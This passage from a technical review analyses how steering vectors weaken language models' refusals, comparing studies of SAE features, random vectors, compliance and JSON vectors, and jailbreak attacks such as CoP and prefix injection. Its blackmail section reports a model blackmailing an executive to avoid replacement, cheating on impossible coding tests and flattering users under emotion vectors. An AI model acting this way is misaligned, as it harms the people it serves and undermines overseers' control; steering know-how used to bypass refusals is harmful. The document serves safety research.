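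The figure of 817 sounds like evidence that most features are dangerous, but it is lower than the average rate alone would suggest. Suppose that every feature had the same 4.6% chance of breaking each request, independently. The share of features that break at least one request would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.046)^{100} \approx 0.99,$$

or about 990 in 1,000. About 490 would break five or more, and the strongest feature would probably break 12 or 13. The real results are more spread out, with 183 features that broke nothing and one that broke 35.

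Differences between requests cannot explain the 183 features that never broke refusal. If all the features were equally potent and only the requests varied in difficulty, even fewer than ten features would be expected never to break it, because almost all of them would succeed on at least one easy request. The features must differ in how much they weaken refusal generally.

A simple model gives a sense of how much. Let each feature have its own expected number of broken requests, and let that number follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 4.6, so that many features are weak and a few are very strong. The number $N$ of requests that a feature breaks then approximately satisfies

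$$P(N \ge k) = \left(\frac{4.6}{5.6}\right)^{k}.$$

| | Observed | Every feature at 4.6% | Exponential spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that break at least one request | 817 | about 990 | about 820 |
| Features that break five or more | 353 | about 490 | about 370 |
| Requests broken by the strongest feature | 35 | 12 or 13 | about 35 |

The exponential model comes close to all three results with only the average fitted. Other distributions might do equally well, and the model doesn't account for differences between requests. Still, it suggests that the strongest feature lies in the tail of a continuous distribution rather than being an outlier with a special connection to harm.

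Random vectors have a similar spread to sparse-autoencoder features. In the revision's appendix, 387 of 1,000 random vectors broke the model's safety behaviour on five or more requests, compared with 353 of 1,000 features. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

### Why a blacklist of features fails

Testing every feature once and banning the dangerous ones would work for an operator if a feature that made the model comply with one harmful request also made it comply with most others, and a feature that passed a few tests also passed the rest.

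Korznikov and colleagues found that features that make a model comply with one harmful request transfer poorly to others. They took features that had worked on a request in one category and measured how often they worked on a random request in another. The rate was often barely above the second category's average. The same was true of random vectors. The only visible pattern was that features that worked on the most resistant categories were slightly more likely to work on the easier ones.

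Weak transfer is compatible with the finding that some features are much stronger than others. In the exponential model, a feature that has broken one request is stronger than average, and its chance of breaking another is about 9%, double the usual 4.6%, but it will still fail on most other requests.

The more damaging problem for a blacklist is that passing one test is weak evidence that a feature is safe. Under the same model, a feature that has passed on one request has an expected failure rate of about 4.4% on others, only slightly below the 4.6% expected before the test. Even the 183 features that broke none of the 100 requests would be expected to break about 0.8% of new requests of the same kind.

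The operator also has to decide how many requests a feature must break before banning it. Banning every feature that broke at least one request would remove 817 of the 1,000 and most of the dictionary's usefulness. Banning only those that broke five or more would remove 353 and leave in use 464 features that had each broken between one and four.

A list of features made at one setting may also not hold at another. In the first version of the study, the strongest feature was "brand identity", which broke the model's refusals on 49 requests. In the revision, it was the modal verb feature, with 35. Both versions used the same SAE, so the ranking evidently depends on other details of the experiment.

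Korznikov and colleagues conclude that comprehensive screening is practically infeasible because it would mean testing every feature against an ever-growing set of harmful requests. That seems right for a whole dictionary of features, particularly on a platform that lets customers choose any feature at any strength. But it is too pessimistic for a developer who wants to deploy one vector at one fixed setting. That developer can measure the vector's failure rate directly, without relying on results from other features, although the tests must still include enough requests of the right kinds.

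The team also found that separate failures can be combined into a much broader one, so poor transfer does not protect against a deliberate attacker.

### A test through a public steering interface

Laboratory experiments might exaggerate the problem because the researchers choose the layer and the steering strength. The team therefore also tested a public interface from Goodfire that let customers steer Llama 3.1 8B with labelled features. They chose the "brand identity" feature, which a company might reasonably use to adjust the style of its marketing text, and kept Goodfire's default steering settings.

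In the examples the team presents, the steered model complied with harmful requests in two ways. Sometimes it began with a disclaimer, or by saying it would not do what the user asked, and then did it anyway. At other times it presented the harmful content as fiction or as a hypothetical. A filter that checks only the opening words for a refusal could miss the first kind of answer, because it starts like a refusal.

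The default settings are the most valuable part of this test because Goodfire chose them for ordinary customers, so the failures cannot be explained by researchers raising the strength until the model failed. However, Goodfire kept the details of the settings proprietary, so the test does not show how they compare with a relative strength of 0.75.

The test showed that a harmless-looking control in a real product could switch off a refusal, but it is weak evidence of how often customers would have encountered the problem. The team chose a feature already known to be highly effective at weakening refusal, and reported five successful examples, two in the main text and three in an appendix, without giving a failure rate. The model behind the interface was also a small open-weight one.

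### Two versions of the results

Korznikov and colleagues made a stronger claim about SAE features in the first version of their paper than in the revision. They originally reported that random steering raised compliance to between 2% and 27%, and that SAE features added another 2 to 4 percentage points. The revised abstract, which also appears on the paper's ICLR conference page, gives 1% to 13% for random steering and describes the risk from SAE features as "comparable".

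| | First version (September 2025) | Revision (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Headline range for random steering | 2–27% | 1–13% |
| SAE features against random vectors | 2–4 points higher | comparable overall; 1–4 points higher on one request |
| Random vectors, Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 3.8% |
| SAE features, Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 4.6% |
| Features that broke five or more requests | 668 of 1,000 | 353 of 1,000 |
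| Random vectors that broke five or more, Llama 8B | 830 of 1,000 | 387 of 1,000 |
| Most requests broken by one feature | 49 | 35 |

Weaker steering probably explains much of the fall. In the first version's appendix, the random vectors had a relative strength of 2 for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen2.5, well beyond the limits that the revision sets for preserving general ability. The steered layer also moved, from a third of the way through the model to halfway. The revised figures are closer to what a sensible operator would see than the older ones, which reflect strong steering.

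The revision's text gives 353 as the number of features that broke five or more requests, but a figure caption still gives 668, the number from the first version. The 353 fits the other results much better. Features broke 4.6 requests on average, so 668 of them could reach five only if most broke five or slightly more, which is unlikely given that 183 features broke none and one broke 35. Another caption gives Llama's overall rate as 4.5% to 5.6%, while the text gives 4.6% for both kinds of vector. The headline range of 1% to 13% also doesn't cover every setting, since Llama reached 18% on the bomb request at a strength of 2.

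Online summaries of the study sometimes combine the old ranges with the new feature counts. The team originally reported that SAE features were 2 to 4 points worse than random vectors, but has since narrowed that result to one request.

In the paper's first version, random vectors made the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 comply roughly a quarter of the time, compared with 5.7% for Falcon3 7B. This counts against assuming that larger models are safer, but it doesn't prove that they are more vulnerable, because the steering strengths may not have been equivalent.

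### Are SAE features dangerous, or is any large disturbance?

The identical averages of 4.6% suggest that the disturbance itself, rather than the direction's meaning, undoes refusal. Interpretable features should have averaged higher than random directions if they were especially good at undoing refusal, and lower if their readable meaning kept their effects contained. With 1,000 vectors of each kind, a true gap of more than about half a percentage point would probably have shown up.

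Random error aside, the comparison is flawed because Korznikov and colleagues applied the random vectors at layer 16 and the SAE features at layer 19. In their experiment with the bomb request, Llama was most vulnerable to random vectors at layer 16 and much less so in late layers. Random vectors at layer 19 might therefore have scored below 4.6%, which would make the features more harmful than random vectors at the same layer. The team compared the two at the same layer only for the bomb request, and there the features were indeed worse, by at most one point at a strength of 0.75. "Comparable" fairly describes the measurements, but whether SAE features carry a modest extra risk is still open.

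Steering vectors of equal length may not disturb a model equally. A model's activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. A uniformly random vector spreads its length over all of them, whereas an SAE learns its directions from real activations, so they tend to lie along the ones the model uses. A better control would draw random vectors that match the natural variation of the activations. If those broke refusal as often as SAE features did, it would be much harder to argue that the features' meanings contributed to the effect.

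A vector's size cannot fully explain its effect on safety. All 1,000 features had the same length, but some produced no compliance with harmful requests while one produced compliance with 35, so a vector's direction matters a great deal even if its label doesn't. The harmful features don't simply point away from refusal, since their cosine similarity with the refusal direction is close to zero. Other steering vectors can make a model safer. Li and colleagues found that vectors for various behaviours raised the success rate of jailbreak attacks by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%, depending on the behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues could not have seen such an improvement, because their unsteered models already refused every request. Their result is evidence that large disturbances often weaken refusal, but it doesn't rule out that some strengthen it.

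The 1,000 features may not resemble the ones developers would use. A strength of 0.75 is a large intervention, and the compliance rates and MMLU scores don't measure how many features produced the effect their labels describe. The "Portuguese" feature did, but *SAEs Are Good for Steering* found that many SAE features steer poorly, and a developer would discard those. The remaining features could be more dangerous than average, because they affect the output more strongly, or less dangerous, because they work at lower strengths.

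An experiment that needs few resources by the field's standards could settle most of this. It would apply random vectors, random vectors matched to the natural variation of the activations, and SAE features that demonstrably steer well, all at layer 19 and on all 100 requests. Each feature would be applied at the lowest strength that achieves its purpose, and the random vectors at the same strengths. If the features still broke refusal as often as the random vectors did, developers could treat the risk as a result of disturbing the model and concentrate on keeping the disturbance small. If the features broke refusal much more often, a weaker push would help less, and developers would need to find out what those features have in common.

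## Safety side effects of vectors that developers build for useful purposes

Korznikov and colleagues took their features from a dictionary without considering whether anyone would want to use them. A developer instead starts from a goal, such as fewer unnecessary refusals, builds a vector for it, checks that it works and leaves it on for every user. Attackers cannot see or change the vector and can only send prompts, as they could before, so any loss of safety comes from the developer's vector.

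Providers do consider steering live products. Goodfire's public interface is one example. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes another, Anthropic's plan to make Claude Fable 5 less effective at frontier AI development using hidden methods, including steering vectors. Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours after heavy criticism. That steering would have restricted the model, and vectors that make a model more useful carry a different risk.

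### A compliance vector and a JSON vector

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built two useful vectors for three open-weight chat models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. One vector makes the model more compliant, and the other makes it answer in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that programs can read.

For the compliance vector, the team took 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday tasks, and paired each with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which the recorded activations vary most, which in this data should be mainly the difference between refusing and complying. The analysis leaves the sign of the direction open, so the team pointed it towards compliance:

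$$v_{\text{comply}} = -v_{\text{refusal}}.$$

The data contains nothing harmful, but the resulting vector is a reversed refusal vector. Arditi and colleagues had already made models answer harmful requests by removing a refusal direction, so we should expect this vector to reduce safety somewhat. The JSON vector is the stronger test of an unintended effect, because the format of an answer has no obvious connection with whether the model should answer.

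The JSON vector is a contrastive vector, averaged over 400 queries with and without an added instruction to answer in JSON. With $u$ for this vector scaled to length 1, the steering step is

$$h' = h + \left(\bar z - h \cdot u\right)u,$$

where $\bar z$ is the average component along $u$ when the prompt asks for JSON. Multiplying the equation by $u$ gives $h' \cdot u = \bar z$, so every steered activation ends up with the component that a JSON request would typically produce. An activation that already has it does not move at all. This avoids the problem with fixed vectors that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* describes, and it leaves no strength for the developer to set.

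Xiong and colleagues added the compliance vector at nine layers with a multiplier of about 1.3, which they chose on Llama 3 and then used for all three models. They wanted a value that kept answers to harmless questions good and refusals low, and they measured refusals on 100 harmful requests from a test set called SorryBench. A developer who cared about safety would want that refusal rate to stay high. So although the vector comes from benign data, its strength was tuned partly on harmful requests, and the safety losses may be larger than a careful developer would accept. The JSON vector doesn't have this problem, because the team picked its layer only for how well it produced valid JSON.

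### What the vectors gain and what they cost

The team tested safety with HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and used a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to judge the answers. They sent each request unchanged, then again through Composition-of-Principles (CoP), an automated attack that rewrites a request with combinations of persuasive techniques until the model complies or the attack runs out of attempts. CoP adapts to the steered model's answers but has no access to its activations.

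| Model and vector | Benefit (100 prompts) | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, CoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, compliance | harmless refusals 9% → 6% | 0% → 16% | 77% → 94.25% |
| Llama 3 8B, compliance | harmless refusals 2% → 0% | 2% → 38.5% | 71% → 81.25% |
| Gemma 7B, compliance | harmless refusals 18% → 1% | 3.25% → 25.5% | 71% → 93.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, JSON | valid JSON 61% → 74% | 0% → 11.5% | 77% → 88.75% |
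| Llama 3 8B, JSON | valid JSON 63% → 69% | 2% → 20% | 71% → 79.5% |
| Gemma 7B, JSON | valid JSON 69% → 81% | 3.25% → 15.5% | 71% → 90.25% |

Llama 3 shows the worst trade-off. It refused only two of 100 harmless prompts without the compliance vector, so there was almost nothing to fix, and the vector raised the share of plain harmful requests it answered from 2% to 38.5%. The improvement on harmless prompts was substantial for Gemma, but for the two Llama models it was small enough to be chance. The Llama models' safety losses, measured on 400 requests, are far too large to be chance.

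The JSON vector's losses are smaller but still well beyond chance, and they matter more because a developer could add this vector to make a model's output easier to process and never think to test refusal. Two missing comparisons limit the conclusion. Xiong and colleagues did not try a random vector of similar size, so the damage may have little to do with JSON, as the experiments with random directions would suggest. They also did not test the obvious alternative of asking for JSON in the prompt, which might also weaken refusal.

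The paper's abstract and introduction describe steering as a "force multiplier" for jailbreaks and mention success rates of up to 99%, but the highest rate in its results is 94.25%. The multiplier claim can be checked roughly. Let $s$ be the share of plain requests that succeed against the steered model and $a$ the share that CoP breaks without steering. If steering and the attack each broke requests independently, the combination would break

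$$1 - (1 - s)(1 - a).$$

With the compliance vector, the rates expected if the effects of steering and the attack only added up are 81% for Llama 2, 78% for Gemma and 82% for Llama 3. The measured rates were 94%, 93.5% and 81%. Steering therefore seems to have made the attack itself more effective against Llama 2 and Gemma, while in Llama 3 the two effects may only have added up. However, a separate experiment in the paper gives 93% for the same combination in Llama 3, which would count as amplification. Xiong and colleagues do not explain the difference.

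There is less evidence from other attacks and models, but it also suggests that steering makes attacks more likely to succeed. In tests with 50 requests on Llama 2, the compliance vector raised the success rate of PAIR, an attack that repeatedly refines one prompt, from 10% to 20%, and that of TAP, which searches a tree of candidate prompts, from 20% to 34%. The JSON vector raised them to 14% and 26%, or only two and three extra successes. The team also tested the compliance vector on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, again with 50 requests. It raised the success rate of plain requests from 0% to 6%, and that of CoP from 62% to 84%. Even with steering, plain requests were much less likely to succeed on this newer, larger model than on Llama 2, but steering still made CoP more effective.

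The measured loss of refusal also depends on the judge. Unsteered Llama 3 refused 25% of harmful SorryBench requests according to one judge, a small classifier, and 86% according to another, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B. Under the compliance vector, the rate from the Mistral judge fell to 30%. Under the JSON vector, it fell by only 3 to 5 points in the three models. The small classifier apparently misses many refusals, at least from Llama 3. It was also used to measure the refusal rates on harmless requests in the table, so those benefits are also less certain than they look.

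### Losing the refusal in the first few words

Xiong and colleagues explain the losses with an idea from earlier work on "shallow" safety alignment, according to which safety training mainly affects how an answer starts. Since each token depends on the ones before it, the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a request $x$ splits into two factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_{\le k} \mid x)\; P(y_{>k} \mid x,\, y_{\le k}).$$

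The first factor covers the opening $k$ tokens, where the model begins either to apologise or to help. The second covers the remaining tokens, where the model mostly continues as it began. A vector that makes "Sure" a little more likely than "Sorry" can therefore change the entire answer. On this account, a vector for JSON output can reduce refusals even though JSON is unrelated to safety, because an answer that starts with a curly bracket doesn't start with an apology, and the model then fills in the fields.

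To test this, the team collected 125 harmful answers that Mistral 7B had written to HarmBench requests, and fed them to the original and steered versions of Llama 3 and Gemma. At each token, they measured how much the two versions' predictions differed using KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. For both vectors, the difference was largest in the first few tokens, especially on harmful requests, and then quickly levelled off.

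The account predicts this result, but the test could hardly have produced a different one. Both versions of the model read the same harmful answer, and its opening words largely determine how it continues, so their predictions should converge whatever the steering did. KL divergence also measures only the size of a change, not its direction, although the team's sample answers do open in a compliant tone or with the start of a JSON structure. A more direct test would be to steer only the first few tokens, or only the later ones, and count the harmful answers.

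A response's early tokens can be at most part of the explanation for these failures, because Llama 3.1 sometimes opened with a refusal and then helped anyway when steered through Goodfire's interface.

The team also looked at how the model represents the requests themselves. A simple linear classifier can tell harmful from harmless prompts by their activations at every layer. If the model decides to refuse by comparing some score $w \cdot h$ with a threshold, steering changes the score to

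$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h + \alpha\, w \cdot v,$$

which moves every prompt by the same amount, and a harmful prompt can end up on the harmless side. In a two-dimensional map of activations at layer 30, 60.8% of harmful prompts crossed over under the compliance vector and 58.2% under the JSON vector. Xiong and colleagues warn that such maps (they used t-SNE, which distorts distances) are only illustrations. The attack success rates give another reason for caution: the two vectors moved nearly the same share of prompts across the line, yet in Llama 3 the compliance vector produced almost twice as many harmful answers. Crossing the line on the map is evidently a poor guide to whether the model complies.

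### Passing the ordinary tests and failing under jailbreaks

A developer might reply that these vectors were badly tuned, and that anyone who checked refusal before release would have noticed. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested vectors tuned with more care. Their goal was also to reduce false refusals, such as a model's refusal to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They call a vector specific if it changes only what it is meant to change, and they distinguish three kinds of specificity:

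- **General specificity** means that the model stays fluent and keeps its scores on unrelated tests.
- **Control specificity** means that closely related behaviour survives. Here, the model must still refuse requests that really are harmful.
- **Robust specificity** means that the related behaviour also survives changed inputs, such as harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt in front.

Goyal and Daumé applied five steering methods to four open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Four of the methods learn a vector from examples and add it to the model's activations. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, computes one direction for false refusals and another for justified refusals, removes some or all of their overlap from the false-refusal direction, and then deletes what remains of that direction from the activations. Goyal and Daumé set up the steering much as a careful developer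 would. For the methods with an adjustable strength, they chose the value that best separated harmless requests that only sound dangerous, which the model should comply with, from harmful ones, which it should refuse. They also included refusals of harmful requests among the desired examples, so that the vectors would preserve those refusals.

To test the last kind of specificity, they put each of 25 jailbreak prompts in front of each of 100 harmful requests, for 2,500 combinations. Unlike CoP's prompts, these don't adapt to the model. The table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, classified as safe. The steered columns show the range across the five methods.

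| Model | Plain requests, unsteered | Plain requests, steered | With jailbreaks, unsteered | With jailbreaks, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 87–98% | 55% | 25–36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88% | 85–93% | 60% | 42–55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95% | 87–96% | 92% | 77–84% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92% | 96% | 60% | 44–50% |

Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. On plain requests it mostly stayed where it was, and in Gemma it rose slightly. (Goyal and Daumé's text speaks of a 35% to 55% drop in the larger Llama model. Those are relative figures, and the absolute loss is 19 to 30 percentage points.)

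The simplest method takes a difference of means, like the contrastive vectors of Panickssery and colleagues. In Qwen, a vector built this way raised compliance by 34 points on a hard set of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests. It lowered scores by 3 points on MMLU and 1 point on a set of maths problems, and it lowered safety on plain harmful requests by 2 points. Safety fell by 16 points on jailbreak prompts, but almost any developer who saw only the other four results would approve the vector.

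A vector can look specific on every ordinary test and still fail when the inputs change. Goyal and Daumé offer a reason. When they plotted activations in two dimensions, harmful requests disguised with a jailbreak prompt lay close to harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer anything in that region will also make it more willing to answer the disguised requests. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model refuses whenever a harmfulness score is above 1, and steering lowers every score by 0.5. The model still refuses a plain harmful request, whose score falls from 3 to 2.5, but answers a disguised one, whose score falls from 1.3 to 0.8. Testing only with plain requests would not reveal the drop in scores.

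This picture also helps explain why, on plain requests, Xiong and colleagues found losses of 16 to 36.5 points with their compliance vector, while Goyal and Daumé mostly found almost none. Xiong and colleagues steered nine layers at once and tuned the strength to reduce refusals, whereas Goyal and Daumé steered at one layer and one token position and tuned the strength to keep justified refusals. The models, test sets and judges also differ, so tuning may not be the whole reason. But it seems likely that good tuning keeps a vector from removing the whole margin on plain requests, while jailbroken requests have little margin to lose.

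Training the vector on harmful examples may not be enough to fix this. Xiong and colleagues tried it in a small follow-up on Llama 3, deriving a vector from 50 harmless prompts with compliant answers and 50 harmful prompts with refusals. Plain harmful requests succeeded 5% of the time with this vector, compared with 36% with the ordinary compliance vector and 4% without steering. Under CoP, the rates were 76%, 93% and 73% respectively. But the model's false refusal rate was only 2% without steering, and the new vector reduced it to 1%, so the vector may be safer mainly because it has less effect. Goyal and Daumé made a fuller comparison of training with and without harmful examples and found no consistent difference in benefits or losses. Partial orthogonalisation, which is designed to protect justified refusals, had among the smaller losses in three models but still made Llama 3.1 8B 25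 points less safe under jailbreaks.

The pattern also appears outside refusal. Goyal and Daumé also built vectors that make a model rely on a supplied document over its own memory, which is useful when the document is more up to date. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors raised the share of answers that followed an updated document from 35% to between 52% and 57%, and accuracy without any document hardly changed. But when the supplied document was on a related topic and did not answer the question, such as one about the 1996 basketball championship for a question about 1994, accuracy fell from 46% to between 21% and 25%. This could be seen as the intended effect carried too far, since the vectors made the model rely on documents even when they did not contain the answer. The same could be said of the failures of compliance vectors. This explanation makes the failures easier to predict, but it does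 not help a user who gets a wrong answer.

### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The experiments above measure only refusal, which is the easiest safety behaviour to count, or factual accuracy. Anthropic has studied other behaviours in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable commercial model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotion words. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion. The team averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions and removed directions that vary a lot in emotionally neutral text. The vectors represent concepts such as "calm" or "desperate", and the team does not claim that the model feels anything.

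In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 times the average activation norm raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting "calm" at the same strength raised it to 66%. Adding "calm" or subtracting "desperate" reduced it to zero. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's own summary, states that the model tested was an early, unreleased snapshot and that the released version rarely resorts to blackmail. The summary gives the 22% as a rate across several scenarios, but Sofroniew and colleagues report it for one, so the exact baseline is unclear.

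These pushes are small. A strength of 0.05 is far below the 0.75 that Korznikov and colleagues used on Llama, and at a single layer it would turn a typical activation by about three degrees. The direction of the push also matters. Adding and subtracting the same vector disturbs the activations by the same amount, yet one produced blackmail in 72% of runs and the other in none. General disturbance cannot explain that difference, though it may explain effects on refusal.

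No developer would deploy a "desperate" vector, but making an assistant calmer or warmer is an ordinary product goal. The "calm" vector seems useful at first because it reduced both blackmail and reward hacking, in which a model passes a test by a trick instead of doing the task. On seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass, the model cheated about 65% of the time with "calm" strongly suppressed and about 10% with it strongly amplified.

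The side effect appeared in a third set of tests, in which the model should push back against a user's mistaken beliefs. Adding "calm", "happy" or "loving" made it more sycophantic. In one test, a user claimed to paint events before they happened and was now afraid to paint disasters. The unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory. With "loving" added at a strength of 0.1, the model called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user to paint hopeful scenes instead. Subtracting these vectors reduced the sycophancy but made the model harsher. A developer who added "calm" to stop a coding assistant from cheating could therefore release a model that passes every test for cheating but is worse at telling users they are wrong.

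Even the effect of calm on reckless behaviour may not carry over to other settings. *Section 4b*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made that model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. This evidence is second-hand and concerns a different model and task. If it holds, whether a vector makes a model more or less safe can depend on the situation, so a developer could not show that a vector is safe with a single test on blackmail.

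Counting only blackmail can also make other harmful behaviour look like an improvement. At a strength of 0.1, the "angry" vector produced less blackmail than it did at 0.025, because the model exposed the executive's affair to the whole company instead of threatening him. Strongly suppressing "calm" often had the same result. Developers cannot rely on the model's text to reveal the problem. When the "desperate" vector made the model cheat on a programming task, the model's written reasoning could stay composed and methodical.

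## Competing explanations of the loss of refusal

Two of the studies above seem to disagree about why steering weakens refusal. Li and colleagues found that a steering vector did more damage the further it pointed away from the model's refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues found that their most harmful features lay almost exactly at right angles to that direction. Both measurements may be right, since the teams used different kinds of vector. But a developer who relies on only one of them will misjudge which vectors are risky and how to repair them.

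Steering might cause the loss of refusal because the vector overlaps with a single refusal direction, because it overlaps with several, because later layers recreate a push against refusal, or because a large vector disturbs the model generally. Any of these explanations is compatible with the idea that steering mostly changes the first few words of an answer, since that idea concerns where in the answer the refusal is lost.

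### Trait vectors that lean towards or away from refusal

Li and colleagues built contrastive vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness, hallucination, self-awareness and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. They chose these traits because none has an explicit connection to refusal. They steered Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B, 14B and 32B) at one layer each, with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. They gave the models harmful requests, either plain or in one of two jailbreak templates. Prefix injection dictates the opening sentence of the answer, and refusal suppression forbids the usual wording of a refusal.

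The largest changes in attack success were a rise of 57 percentage points and a fall of 50. Most changes on plain requests stayed under 15 points, but some traits added more than 30 with a template. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect. In the paper's opening figure, the self-awareness vector raises attack success on Qwen 14B from 4% to 42% by itself and to 80% with a template. The rise to 42% is hard to reconcile with the much smaller changes reported in the text for plain requests, so it is probably best treated as an extreme case.

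Some of the results match the labels. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect of a more agreeable model, but steering towards coordination with other AIs or hostility to LGBTQ rights made them less successful. Li and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the vectors' geometry rather than their meaning, but the two explanations may overlap. Arditi and colleagues warned that the refusal direction might represent "harm" or "danger", and a vector built from hostile or conspiratorial answers could point partly towards it because of what those answers mean. The label would then give some information about the vector's effect on safety, but not enough to replace a test.

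The same vectors also changed how often the Qwen models refused harmless requests. Strengthening the self-awareness vector, which points away from refusal, reduced these false refusals, while strengthening the anti-LGBTQ vector, which points towards refusal, sharply increased them. A lower attack success rate under the anti-LGBTQ vector may therefore only mean that the model refuses more requests of all kinds.

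### How well the cosine predicts the damage

To test the connection, Li and colleagues summarised each vector's effect as the change in attack success rate (ASR) per unit of multiplier:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}(1.5) - \mathrm{ASR}(-1.5)}{3}.$$

They then fitted a straight line for each model, with $\hat r$ for the refusal direction scaled to length 1:

$$\text{slope} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \cos(v, \hat r) + \varepsilon.$$

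For each of the three conditions, the table gives $R^2$, the share of variation in slopes that the cosine accounts for. The last column shows how much the average change in attack success shrank when the team removed the refusal component from the vectors.

| Model | $R^2$, plain | $R^2$, prefix injection | $R^2$, refusal suppression | Reduction after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 11% |
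| Llama 2 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 19% |

Under prefix injection, which the team treats as its main case, $R^2$ is at least 0.85 in five models but 0.02 in Qwen 3B. The Qwen 3B result is weak evidence against the relationship, because steering changed that model's attack success by only 1.4 points on average, leaving little for the cosine to predict. The relationship does hold for Qwen 3B in the other two conditions.

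A bigger worry is that there are probably only nine vectors. The paper doesn't state the number, but it lists nine traits, and the correlation of 0.15 and p-value of 0.696 it reports for Qwen 3B are consistent with nine points but not eight or ten. With nine points, a measured correlation of −0.93, as reported for Llama 2 and Gemma, is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.70 and −0.99. The main evidence for a real relationship is that it recurs in 17 of the 18 fits, but the fits are not independent because they all use the same nine traits.

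Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap. Under refusal suppression, $\gamma_1$ steepens from −32 in Qwen 3B to −242 in Qwen 32B. In the 32B model, a cosine lower by 0.1 goes with about 24 more points of attack success per unit of multiplier. On plain requests, $\gamma_1$ shows no clear trend, with values of −22, −27, −20 and −29 from the smallest Qwen to the largest. The fit also ignores the length of the vectors. The push along the refusal direction is $m\lVert v\rVert\cos(v,\hat r)$ for a multiplier $m$, so longer vectors in larger models would produce a steeper line even if the models were equally sensitive.

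### Removing the refusal component

A correlation cannot tell whether the refusal component does the damage. Li and colleagues therefore removed it from each vector before steering, using a simple projection:

$$v^{\perp} = v - (v \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r.$$

The new vector, $v^{\perp}$, is orthogonal to $\hat r$. This method changes only the vector the operator adds and leaves the model's own refusal component alone, whereas the ablation of Arditi and colleagues removes that component. If overlap with one direction were the whole explanation, steering with $v^{\perp}$ should hardly affect refusal.

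It still had most of its effect. Averaged over the three conditions, the typical change in attack success shrank by 11% to 25%, depending on the model. In Qwen 14B under prefix injection, the change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

This result is hard to reconcile with the strong correlations. Suppose the fitted line for Qwen 14B described cause and effect and passed close to the origin. Removing the refusal component would then leave only the scatter around the line. With an $R^2$ of 0.91, that scatter has a spread of $\sqrt{1 - 0.91} = 0.3$ times the original, so the typical change should have fallen by roughly 70%, but it fell by 16%. Chance variation explains some of the remaining change where the original effects were only a few points, as on plain requests, but it doesn't explain a change of 17 points.

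A vector's cosine with the refusal direction is evidently a good predictor of the loss of refusal but a much weaker cause of it. Vectors with a negative cosine must tend to share some other property that causes most of the loss. Projecting out the refusal direction also removes very little of a typical vector. If the cosine is −0.3, $v^{\perp}$ is still 95% as long as $v$.

Projection works much better on vectors that someone has deliberately corrupted to have a large overlap. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) reports that projection closed 82% of the gap between such vectors, which had mean cosines of 0.22 to 0.59, and clean ones. Developers can therefore use it as a quick first repair when the cosine is large, but the resulting vector still needs testing.

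### Harmful features at right angles to refusal

Korznikov and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and each of the 30 SAE features that had broken the most refusals in Llama 3.1 8B. The mean was 0.027, with a spread of 0.021.

A random direction in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine with the refusal direction of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$ in size. A mean of 0.027 over 30 features is probably more than chance, but it is tiny. At a relative strength of 0.75, a feature with this cosine moves the activation along the refusal direction by $0.75 \times 0.027 \approx 0.02$, or 2% of the average activation norm. At the same strength, a feature with a cosine of −0.3 would move it by 22.5%, about eleven times as far.

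It is unclear whether even this small push is toward refusal or away from it. The paper describes the refusal direction as one that bypasses safety when added, whereas adding the direction of Arditi and colleagues makes a model refuse. The sign matters little, though. Among the seven features that the appendix lists individually, one with a cosine of −0.022 broke 29 requests and one with a cosine of +0.024 broke 25, and the seven cosines average almost exactly zero. If a push along this direction caused the failures, features that push opposite ways should not both be among the worst.

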